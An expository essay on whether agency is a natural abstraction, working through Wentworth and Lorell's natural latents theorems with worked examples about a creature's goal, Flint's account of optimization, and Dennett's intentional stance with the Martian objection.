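# Is agency a natural abstraction? Whether independent observers and learners come to recognise the same agents

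## The question and the ideas it depends on

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People quickly and easily divide the world into agents and everything else. They see a dog looking for a ball as an agent, but not the ball. A natural abstraction is a way of summarising part of the world that a wide range of learners in the same environment would learn to use. The question of whether agency is a natural abstraction is therefore whether any capable observer would arrive at this division, or whether it reflects human ancestry, culture and interests. Philosophy, developmental psychology, the study of animal behaviour and machine learning each provide some of the evidence.

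If a small dot on a screen moves along a wall, turns the corner at its end and stops against a large dot on the other side, most adults would say that the small dot was trying to reach the large one. Another observer could record the same event as a complete list of positions and times. The two descriptions lead to different expectations if the wall is then removed. An observer who saw a goal expects the dot to go straight across, while an observer with only the list has no particular reason to expect a straight path. Expecting a system to keep pursuing an outcome when circumstances change is called goal attribution. It requires no words, so researchers can look for it in an infant, a monkey or a neural network as well as in an adult.

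### Three claims

Someone who calls agency a natural abstraction may be making as many as three claims. The agreement claim is that different observers draw a similar line between agents and other things. The causal claim adds that they do so because of how the world is. The definition claim is that scientists could adopt the shared line as their definition of an agent. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, so evidence for one does not establish those that follow.

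Observers can agree without the world having caused their agreement. English speakers use the same sound to mean "dog" because they copied one another, and nothing about dogs explains the choice. Agreement can also come from shared ancestry. If evolution had given all mammals a detector tuned to things with legs and eyes, they would all pick out the same things and make the same mistakes, and those mistakes would reveal more about mammals than about agents.

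The causal claim can likewise be true while the definition claim is false. Nearly everyone can tell trees from other plants because tall woody plants resemble each other in ways that matter to anyone who wants shade or timber. But trees do not form a single line of descent, so a botanist who classifies by ancestry cannot use "tree" as a category, although a forester can. Whether a category that serves some purposes but not others is a natural kind is an old dispute. The word "natural" does not help settle it because the word has two meanings. Philosophers have traditionally applied it to divisions that exist whether or not any mind finds them, as Scholz (2025) notes in *Conceptual spaces*, whereas in "natural abstraction" it describes what learners end up using.

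### Abstractions, latent variables and representations

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, uses this example in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He also describes balls bouncing around in a closed box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about a ball's position grows with every collision, until the early positions are useless for predicting the later ones. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, so they are the only facts about the early state that remain useful. Wentworth proposes more generally that a good abstraction keeps the information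 that is still relevant far away, in space or in time, after noise has erased the rest.

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that explains the observations but is not directly observed itself. For example, a coin's bias is a latent variable that people infer from seeing heads and tails. In the scene with the wall, the dot's positions are observed, and its goal, if it has one, is a latent variable that explains the detour. A learner does not have to include a goal in its model, so the question is whether all learners that need to predict scenes like this one would find it worth including.

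A representation is an internal state of a mind or network that carries information about something and plays a part in processing. Wentworth pointed out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a simulation tracking every molecule in a forest contains all there is to know about the trees, but has no unit for "tree" that it could use. Similarly, a system might predict the dot's path perfectly without representing a goal. Many trained neural networks do have a unit for "tree", which may be a single neuron or a direction in the combined activity of several.

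### Agents and their neighbours

Three other categories overlap with that of agents, and a study meant to measure one of them can easily measure another. An animate thing is alive or appears alive. A self-moving thing starts or changes its own motion without an outside push. An optimizer is a process, with or without a mind, that reliably moves the world towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points. For every pair of categories, the examples below include something that belongs to one but not the other.

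| | Agent | Animate | Self-moving | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog fetching a ball | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess program | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tree | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wind-up toy car | no | no | yes | no |
| Ball rolling into a valley | no | no | no | yes |

The chess program pursues a win without being alive or going anywhere. The toy car drives itself into the skirting board and keeps pushing. The entries under "optimizer" apply the test from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), which is whether a whole physical system tends towards a few target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley passes because it ends at the bottom wherever it starts on the slopes and whatever knocks it receives. A satellite fails because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge. A tree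 passes because it carries on growing upwards after losing a piece of bark, but Flint does not count it as a goal-directed agent.

Flint compares two systems to show how agents might differ from other optimizers. In one, a ball is alone in a valley, and in the other, a robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier is put across the slope, the lone ball stops there, but the robot lifts its ball over. Like the earlier example of the wall on the screen, this suggests that agents withstand a wider variety of obstacles than other optimizers do. Agents' targets are also easier to change. Altering a few entries in a robot's memory can give it a new destination, while no microscopic change will make a ball roll somewhere else. A tree falls between the two, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in all its cells at once. Flint describes a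 continuous series of systems from the lone ball to the robot. If that is right, observers could agree on the ordering and still disagree about where agents begin.

Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, classes an agent as a special type of optimization process, one that is "trying" to make the changes it makes. Most of the difficulty is in saying what "trying" means. The definition also fits incompetent agents poorly, because a person who has no idea how to pick a lock and fails every time is pursuing a goal without reliably bringing anything about.

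### Where the question came from

The philosophical half of the question goes back to Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In this method, which he called the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that belief is a "perfectly objective phenomenon" but that only someone who adopts this strategy can see it. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he gave a criterion for this objectivity. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, even if nobody has found that description. He added that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that humans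 miss. A pattern of beliefs and desires could therefore be real even if some capable observers never noticed it.

Wentworth says in AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that he came to the subject from biology and finance. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. When sugar dissolves nearby, the cell tracks whether the concentration is rising as it swims. It keeps going if the concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. But biologists' equations for the cell describe how chemical quantities change over time, and nobody had a method for deriving a goal or a model of the world from those equations.

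Financial markets presented the opposite problem. Even an ideal market has no single fixed scale of preference, although markets are very hard to exploit and certain theorems appear to show that a trader nobody can exploit must behave as if it were maximising one. The prices a market will accept depend on which of its members have profited from past trades. If members who favour Apple shares have done well, for example, the market as a whole favours Apple more. People still describe bacteria and markets as agents, and Wentworth took the usefulness of these descriptions as a sign that they track something mathematics could capture.

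Wentworth's more general answer was the natural abstraction hypothesis. The 2021 version has three parts: most physical systems have short summaries that contain all the information relevant far away; these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review, distinguished the hypothesis that many learners share abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. Learners could share abstractions even if his description is wrong. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states conditions under which one learner can be sure that its latent variables can be translated into another's.

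The general hypothesis does not guarantee that "agent" is among the shared concepts. Wentworth himself was uncertain about a related concept, human values. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would develop a simple internal representation of human values. By 2023 he was listing "human values" as a plausible example of a phrase that different people use for different things. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns what networks learn and the second concerns what people mean, but together they give little reason to assume convergence for any concept that nobody has checked.

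### Why all the crabs?

The 2023 remark comes from Wentworth's essay *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, which contains the argument that makes the question worth asking. Several lineages of crustaceans have separately evolved the body of a crab. A biologist who assumed that all crabs had a common crab ancestor would find the deep differences between them puzzling. Once she learns that the lineages are separate, she has to explain the resemblance instead.

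Wentworth applies the same reversal to agents. The view that agency is subjective, with each observer deciding what to treat as an agent, explains why one person sees a colleague as pursuing a plan where another sees a set routine. It doesn't explain why people agree as much as they do ("Humans yes, rocks no"), or why they tend to accept the same considerations as relevant even when they disagree. Wentworth therefore thinks Dennett's view is correct but incomplete. He makes the same point about probability. The rules of subjective probability allow someone to grow more certain with each sunrise that the sun will not rise again, but people don't settle on reasoning that way.

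*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) uses word learning to show how much agreement between people needs explaining. A one-megabyte image file holds 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into dogs and non-dogs. Each labelled example rules out at best half of the remaining ways. A learner with no prior leanings would therefore need around 2^8,000,000 examples to learn the word "dog", but people need only one to five. They must already have a short list of candidate meanings, and their lists must largely match.

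The arithmetic does not explain why the lists are short. Regularities in the world could be the cause, and so could inborn biases that all humans share. The crab analogy is weakest on the same point. Biologists could rule out a common crab ancestor by comparing anatomy and genes, but the people who agree about humans and rocks belong to one species, have similar eyes and have been talking to each other all their lives. Common ancestry is still a good explanation for their agreement. Wentworth expects the answer usually to be some structure in the world that is useful to recognise whatever one's goals, but the essay is meant to pose the question and does not defend that answer.

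One reader who replied to the essay instead disputes the premise, arguing that disagreement about agents does not make agency subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and heat turned out to be a definite thing. The reader also predicts that "agency" will break up into several concepts, and that the puzzling cases will have some of the ingredients but not others. That would not affect the causal claim, but it would be a problem for the definition claim, at least for anyone hoping for a single definition.

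### What would count as evidence

Wentworth treats the degree of convergence as something to measure. He advises against measuring it by asking for definitions, because people are bad at describing how they use a word. It is better to ask them which things the word covers. With infants, animals and networks, researchers have to infer the category from what the observer expects, looks at or computes. At a minimum, the agreement claim requires that different observers, tested in this way, group the same things together.

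Agreement on easy cases shows little about whether observers recognise agency in the same way, because people differ from rocks in many respects at once. An observer who sorted by warmth, or by the presence of a face, would also sort them correctly. Hard cases separate these cues. An observer who tracks life will group a tree with a dog, while one who tracks goals will group a chess program with the dog. Dennett gives harder cases: a thermostat, a clam that keeps its shell shut until the danger has passed, and lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Observers need not reach a firm verdict on any of these. If they hesitate over the same cases, and the same change in the facts moves their judgments in the same direction, they match more closely than observers who only agree about rocks.

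Testing the causal claim requires observers who did not learn the category from one another or inherit it from a common source. Two adults from societies with little contact are more independent than two from the same town, though they still share a species. Infants have had less time to be taught, but they have human brains. Other animals have not been taught human concepts, but the more closely they are related to humans, the more of the same mechanisms for recognising agents they may have inherited. A neural network has no ancestors in this sense, but if it was trained on human writing, its training data included many sentences about what people want.

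## A mathematical test for concepts that different learners will share

Testing observers one at a time can show that they agree, but not that the next observer will. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell look for a guarantee that also covers untested observers. They ask when a learner can be sure, from her own model alone, that any other learner who makes the same predictions also has the information in her concept.

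Good predictions do not show which concepts a learner uses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still work in completely different ways. One observer of the dot on the screen might predict its path by assuming it has a goal, and another by using a long list of rules about turning at corners. If their predictions always match, watching the dot for longer will not show that one model is right and the other wrong.

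### Two learners with the same predictions

The two learners, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, which means that each has a model that gives a probability to everything they might observe and each updates it by the rules of probability. Both look at the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be readings from two places, or records of two periods of time. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with a latent variable Λ_B, which may be quite different. They must, however, give the same probability to every combination of observations:

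P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

Their predictions about anything other than X₁ and X₂ can differ. Each learner's latent must also account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This condition is mediation, and in symbols it is:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

The observations are independent for anyone who knows the latent. A standard example is rolling a die with an unknown weighting. A run of sixes gives an observer reason to expect more sixes, because it suggests that the die favours them. But someone who knows the weighting learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones. The independence only has to hold within the learner's own model, so Alice can check it without access to Bob's.

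Redundancy is the condition that each observation alone is enough to recover the latent. There must be a rule f₁ for reading it from X₁ and a rule f₂ for reading it from X₂, with both giving the same answer:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant across small patches of its frame, since any one patch reveals it. In practice a patch may leave some doubt, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by the entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty before the coin lands. Redundancy holds approximately if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both small.

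A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take two chunks of the gas, far enough apart not to affect each other directly. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the other, because many collisions have scrambled any other connection between them. The temperature therefore also mediates between the chunks.

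Other facts about the gas fail either mediation or redundancy. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is redundant, but it does not mediate, because someone who knows only that the gas is above 50°C can still learn about one chunk's exact temperature by measuring the other. The temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll mediates, but it is not redundant, because neither chunk reveals the die roll. According to an earlier version of *Natural Latents*, a mediator must contain enough information and a redundant latent must not contain too much.

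### The two theorems

According to Theorem 1, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe that carries all the information the two observations share. A fact that both observations reveal is shared information, so it must go through the pipe.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are always equal, because both equal Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of the mediator determines the value of Λ′.

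The theorem also survives small errors. Let ε_med be the number of bits that the observations still reveal about each other once Λ is known, and let ε_red be the larger of the two uncertainties about Λ′. Then:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

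Theorem 2 answers the original question about Alice and Bob. Suppose they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both of their latents mediate between these variables. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from Theorem 1, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob could use the first observation, X₁, as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. It can therefore be recovered from either observation, which makes it redundant and hence natural.

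Alice's latent has to mediate for this to work. Otherwise she could label every scene "something", and Bob could always work out her label, but it would explain nothing. If both have natural latents, each can work out the other's, so the latents differ only in how they name the same values.

When Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he remembers every molecule in the first chunk of gas. The temperature is a function of what he remembers, but he may never have calculated it, just as the simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest has no unit for "tree". The theorems show that Bob's latent must contain the information, but not that he represents it separately.

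Wentworth and Lorell do expect real learners to go further than this Bob. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that can pass only limited information between its parts would tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that has to cope with losing any single input would tend to track it. They offer both points as intuitions and have not proved them, so the claim that brains or networks will come to represent a natural latent needs evidence about brains and networks as well as the theorems.

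### A creature that wants one of two objects

The paper's worked examples are gases, dice, coins and random processes, not agents, but the same test applies to a goal. Suppose a creature wants either object A or object B, with equal probability, and its goal never changes. Alice and Bob watch it in two separate episodes. Across trials, it picks the object it wants 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. X₁ is the record of its choices in one episode, X₂ is the record from the other, and the candidate natural latent is the creature's goal.

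Mediation holds exactly, because an observer who already knows that the creature wants A will expect it to choose A on 90% of trials, whatever happened before. An observer who does not know the goal and sees the creature choose A in one episode will think it more likely to choose A in the other.

Redundancy depends on how long the episodes are. If each episode is a single trial and the creature picks A, an observer should be 90% confident that it wants A. The remaining uncertainty is:

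H(goal | episode) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Theorem 1 doubles the redundancy error, so it allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the goal even when Bob's latent is known. The goal had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the theorem guarantees very little here.

Five trials per episode leave much less doubt, about 0.04 bits on average. The creature makes the same choice all five times in 59% of episodes, which leaves almost no doubt. It splits four to one in 33% of episodes, which leaves 0.015 bits. A three-to-two split leaves 0.47 bits, the same as a single trial, but it occurs in only 8% of episodes.

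| Trials per episode | Chance that the creature mostly picks the object it does not want | Redundancy error (bits) | Limit from Theorem 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In a similar case from the earlier version of *Natural Latents*, two single flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip is too little data to identify the bias. Two observers who catch only glimpses of a creature may likewise describe it differently without either making a mistake.

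A machine with a weighted spinner that lands on A 90% of the time, or on B 90% of the time, would produce the same table as a creature that wants one of the objects. The test identifies which object the creature tends to choose, but that tendency could equally be called a goal, a habit or a bias. Changing the circumstances helps to separate these. If A and B swap sides between episodes, a creature with a habit of going left will reach a different object each time, while a creature that wants A will reach A both times. So a latent that an observer can recover from episodes with different layouts and starting points is a better candidate for a goal than one she can recover only from repeats of the same scene.

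### Two ways for a goal to fail

Suppose instead that the creature chooses a new goal at random before each episode. Redundancy then fails, because the second episode contains no information about the first episode's goal. Someone who sees only the second remains a full bit uncertain about that goal, however many trials there are. Even if the goal switches between episodes only 10% of the time, an observer who can read the goal perfectly from one episode is still 0.47 bits uncertain about the goal in the other.

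Animals often change their goals, as when a dog loses interest in a ball and goes to look for food. Wentworth and Lorell's treatment of random processes suggests which goals could still pass the test. If part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest becomes unpredictable, the stable part should be an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period. The dog's wish for the ball could pass the test for a period of a few minutes. Over a year, observers would be more likely to share a variable that changes more slowly, such as what the dog usually likes to do.

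A shared obstacle causes the opposite failure. Suppose again that the goal is fixed, but the observers record the creature's route as well as its choices. The same wall is present in both episodes, and it forces every route to the left or every route to the right, with equal probability. The goal is as easy to recover as before. But an observer who knows the goal and sees the creature go left in one episode can predict that it will go left in the other. The episodes share one bit of information that the goal does not explain, so the goal does not mediate.

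This failure is less serious than a changing goal. Theorem 1 requires only that the goal is redundant, so any latent of Bob's that mediates must still determine the goal. But the natural latent is now the goal and the wall's position together, so Bob could store the pair as a single variable with four values and never treat the goal separately. Two episodes from ordinary life also share much besides a goal, including the weather, the floor and the size of the animal.

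Better-chosen observations can separate the goal from the wall. If X₁ is an episode at the wall and X₂ is an episode with the same creature in an open field, the episodes share only the goal. Pairing two different creatures at the same wall would isolate the wall instead. A related theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, deals with many latents at once and attaches each to the set of observations it influences. It gives conditions under which two learners' whole collections of latents correspond. A goal and a wall that influence exactly the same observations would still end up in one variable, so here too the learners need to have seen the creature in more than one place.

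### From one creature's goal to the category "agent"

A result about one dog's goal, such as wanting a certain ball, does not automatically extend to the category "agent", which covers dogs, people and chess programs. Wentworth and Lorell met the same problem with colour. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker pen, and also over the parts of a car. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* they ask what makes these the same redness. Their theorem shows that if a latent is natural, in a suitably robust way, over a mixture of several probability distributions, it is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. They do not explain there how the theorem would settle the question about colour.

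One way to test the category is to treat the label "agent" or "not an agent" as the latent and two episodes of a system's behaviour as the observations. Redundancy is plausible, because a long enough episode might well reveal the label. Mediation fails badly, because knowing only that the system is an agent doesn't tell an observer whether it wants A or B. With five trials per episode, the two episodes still share more than 0.9 bits of information about which it wants.

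If the label is redundant, Theorem 1 guarantees that every mediator determines it. But the guarantee also covers every other fact that both episodes reveal, however arbitrary, such as whether the creature wants A or has stripes. Likewise, whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant across the chunks, but so is whether it is above 100°C, and the theorem gives no reason to draw a line at either temperature. If systems form a continuous series from the ball in the valley to the robot, as Flint describes, learners could all have the information needed to place a system on the series and still divide the series at different points.

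A kind such as "dog" could pass the test in another way. Here the observations are two groups of dogs, and the latent is everything that is true of dogs in general, such as their anatomy and behaviour. A learner can discover these general truths from either group. Once she knows them, she learns nothing more about one group by studying the other, except whatever those particular dogs happen to have in common.

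For "agent" to pass this test, someone would have to find general truths about agents that a learner could recover from either a sample of dogs or a sample of chess programs. One such truth might be that agents find ways around obstacles, and another that they change course when they get new information. The truths would also have to account for everything that studying dogs can teach someone about chess programs, and they would have to be specific to agents. If they also held for trees and for balls in valleys, the shared concept would be "optimizer". If they could be recovered only from living things, it would be "animate thing", and a learner who rarely meets a chess program might never need the concept "agent". *Natural Latents* sets this standard but does not try to show that "agent" meets it.

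### What the guarantee assumes

In practice, two observers never make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that nearly equal predictions can have very different natural latents. Their example is a communication line with a million random bits as input and a million bits as output. If the line works, the output is a copy of the input, and the natural latent is the whole million-bit message. If the line is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty.

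Now suppose Alice is almost certain the line works and Bob is almost certain it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the standard measure of distance between probability distributions, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, since that is roughly how much evidence it would take to convert either to the other's view. Each has a latent that is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but the two latents differ by a million bits.

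Several readers doubted that this is a defect. A probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ is less than one in a thousand trillion, so Alice and Bob disagree profoundly about the line and can reasonably describe it differently. One reader compared them to scientists who reorganise a whole field after a single decisive experiment. Another suggested that a realistic learner would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and then work out which hypothesis was true. Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix. If each learner builds the latent by a particular random resampling method, the learners will roughly agree on what each value of the latent implies about the observations, even though their latents still contain very different amounts of information. The general limit they proved for this method gets worse as the number of observations grows.

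The counterexample matters for agency because observers often disagree in this way. Someone who is nearly sure that a dot on a screen is drifting at random would not use a goal to predict its motion, but someone who is nearly sure that a person is steering it would. The theorem applies to these two only once they have seen enough to make the same predictions, and then only to the observations on which they agree.

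Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. The creature's goal is a good natural latent if they compare two blocks of five trials, but a poor one if they compare the same ten trials individually. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell point out that treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves of 500 gives a much better guarantee than treating them as 1,000 separate observations. With an animal, the learners also have to agree on where it ends and its surroundings begin, and that boundary depends partly on the observer's choices.

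A natural latent may not exist. An exact one must be a fact that can be determined with certainty from each observation and that explains everything the observations share. If every combination of observations is possible, however unlikely, an exact latent exists only when the observations are unrelated, and it then contains no information. The two-object creature could in principle choose wrongly a thousand times in a row, so its goal is never an exact natural latent. Every useful application depends on the approximate version, with errors small enough for the limit in Theorem 1 to be informative.

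Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker form of redundancy, which they call stochastic. The latent can remain uncertain, as long as someone who has seen one observation would learn nothing more about it from the other. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs over at about the same temperature at which a bather stops having goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the bather's skin, but she still doesn't know exactly what it is. She knows only whether it is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. That cruder fact meets the stricter condition, which Wentworth and Lorell call deterministic redundancy.

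Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, so it would help to know that whenever one exists, a deterministic one with a similar error exists too. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of this in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. Lorell produced a new proof in August 2026 with the help of AI models, and a computer checked it in the formal language Lean. The new proof shows that the best deterministic latent over two observations has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. That is still too large for many purposes, because a stochastic error of 0.01 bits would allow a deterministic error of 0.96 bits, and a choice between two equally likely goals involves only 1 bit of uncertainty. Numerical tests suggest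 that the true factor is close to 2.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorems concern concepts that learners use for prediction. A sceptic replying to the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* accepts that an AI's concepts may match human ones for purely predictive matters, such as electrons, but expects them to diverge as they come to concern "affordances and actions", meaning what a system can do and what it might do next. People use the concept of an agent in both ways, to forecast what a dog will do and to decide whether to bargain with something, threaten it or blame it. Two observers who make the same forecasts might still disagree about what counts as an agent for those other purposes.

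Wentworth and Lorell discourage applying their theory directly to large language models. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, the reply was that anyone trying to do this is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. They plan to complete a theory of agency before putting it into practice. The mathematics also gives a reason for caution, because the theorems are about explicit probability models in which the latents and observations are already identified, and in a language model neither is labelled. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity that tracks a character's goal would still have to show that it can be recovered from separate passages of the story and that it accounts for what those passages have in common. Similarity between two networks' internal activity does not establish either condition.

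## Whether goal-based prediction picks out agents for every observer

The theorems about Alice and Bob cover only learners who already make the same predictions, and they do not show that either learner would represent a goal as a separate variable. A different argument for convergence starts from the cost of predicting. It draws on the account of the intentional stance that Dennett gave in *True Believers*, although his own aim was to explain what beliefs are. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

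1. Some systems are far cheaper to predict from their goals than from their parts.
2. Predictors with limited time, memory and information look for cheap predictions.
3. Limited predictors who have to deal with such systems will therefore represent goals.

If the argument works, it supports the causal claim, because observers with different ancestors and no contact with each other would all have the same reason to think in terms of goals.

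### How much a goal can save

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the observer has to use the physical stance again. An observer who takes the intentional stance ignores the mechanism as well, and considers only what the thing wants and knows.

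Goal-based prediction can save an enormous amount of work. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies towards him. To reach the same prediction through physics, an observer would have to trace light from the brick to his eyes and then signals from his eyes to his muscles. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes an artificial case in which the physics is completely known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a single rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on. A large enough pattern, of something like ten trillion cells, can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could in principle play chess against itself. An observer could calculate every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps and be certain of the result. But once she knew which patterns stood for which moves, she could predict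 White's next move by working out in her head what it ought to be.

She would sometimes be wrong. Dennett estimates that treating a chess player as rational usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. If the remaining moves are equally likely, she still needs about 3.3 fewer bits (log₂ 10) to specify each move than someone who knows only the rules.

A goal can also give correct predictions and save nothing. In Dennett's example, someone could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew it would not move, and the speaker chose the belief and the desire to fit. Almost anything will fit some goal, so the first premise is about how much a goal saves.

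The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains why attributing goals to animals simplifies prediction. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical process is likely to cover all of these behaviours and nothing else, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them. A falling stone's behaviour has no such variety for a goal to unify, because one law covers all of it.

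### From cheap predictions to shared goals

The second premise is plausible for people. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that human learning can be understood as extracting compressible patterns from sensory input. Any learner with a finite brain or computer has some reason to do the same. But learners who look for predictions that take little computation can still settle on different ones, because a simpler pattern usually produces more errors. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many mistakes. Brown finds further structure in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but takes much longer over each calculation, and both can get rich. People rarely choose between these approaches deliberately, because evolution has built most of the choice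 into their sense organs and culture has added the rest. Two people may therefore make the same trade-off because they inherited it from the same source.

Dennett also imagines Jones and Brown holding rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree and are about equally reliable over the years, but they sometimes lead to conflicting predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. When one man's prediction fails, he can treat it as one of the errors he had allowed for. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. Both men still treat her as an agent, so observers could agree on which things have goals without agreeing on what those goals are.

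The inference also assumes that goals are the simplest way to predict behaviour. A learner that meets only moths could predict them well enough with the rule "flies towards light". It would need goals only when the list of such rules became longer than a goal plus a few facts about the surroundings. A learner that never has to predict an animal needs neither the rules nor the goals.

### The Martian who needs only physics

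Dennett retells Robert Nozick's objection to the intentional stance. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the Dow Jones average days in advance by following the particles on Wall Street, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. They would see a human as an engineer sees a thermostat. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* connects this objection with the lectern. To exclude the lectern, Dennett required that the intentional stance provide predictions that nobody could get without it. But which predictions someone can get without it depends on the observer, and the Martians could get all of them from physics.

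Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss what different actions have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. But they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

Dennett illustrates the point with an imagined contest. A human and a Martian both hear a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up some wine, because he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate much more to reach it, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. A member of Dennett's audience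 pointed out that if the Martian also calculated the physics of the human's brain, it would have known what the human was going to say. Dennett accepted this, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the human could get the answer right with so little information.

A Martian with unlimited computing power could probably resolve that puzzle too, by simulating every other way of placing the order and finding that the market reacted the same way each time. It would have all the information in the pattern without having formed the concept, like Bob when he remembers every molecule of the gas. The example therefore shows that the argument from saving computation applies only to observers whose computation is limited, but it does not show that the pattern is unreal.

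Dennett also argues that Martians who bet, theorise and talk to each other must already treat themselves and each other as having beliefs and desires, and so must have those concepts. This is a separate argument for convergence, based on communication, and it assumes that nobody could hold a conversation using physics alone. Communicating with each other would give the Martians the concept of an agent, but no reason to apply it to humans, let alone dogs.

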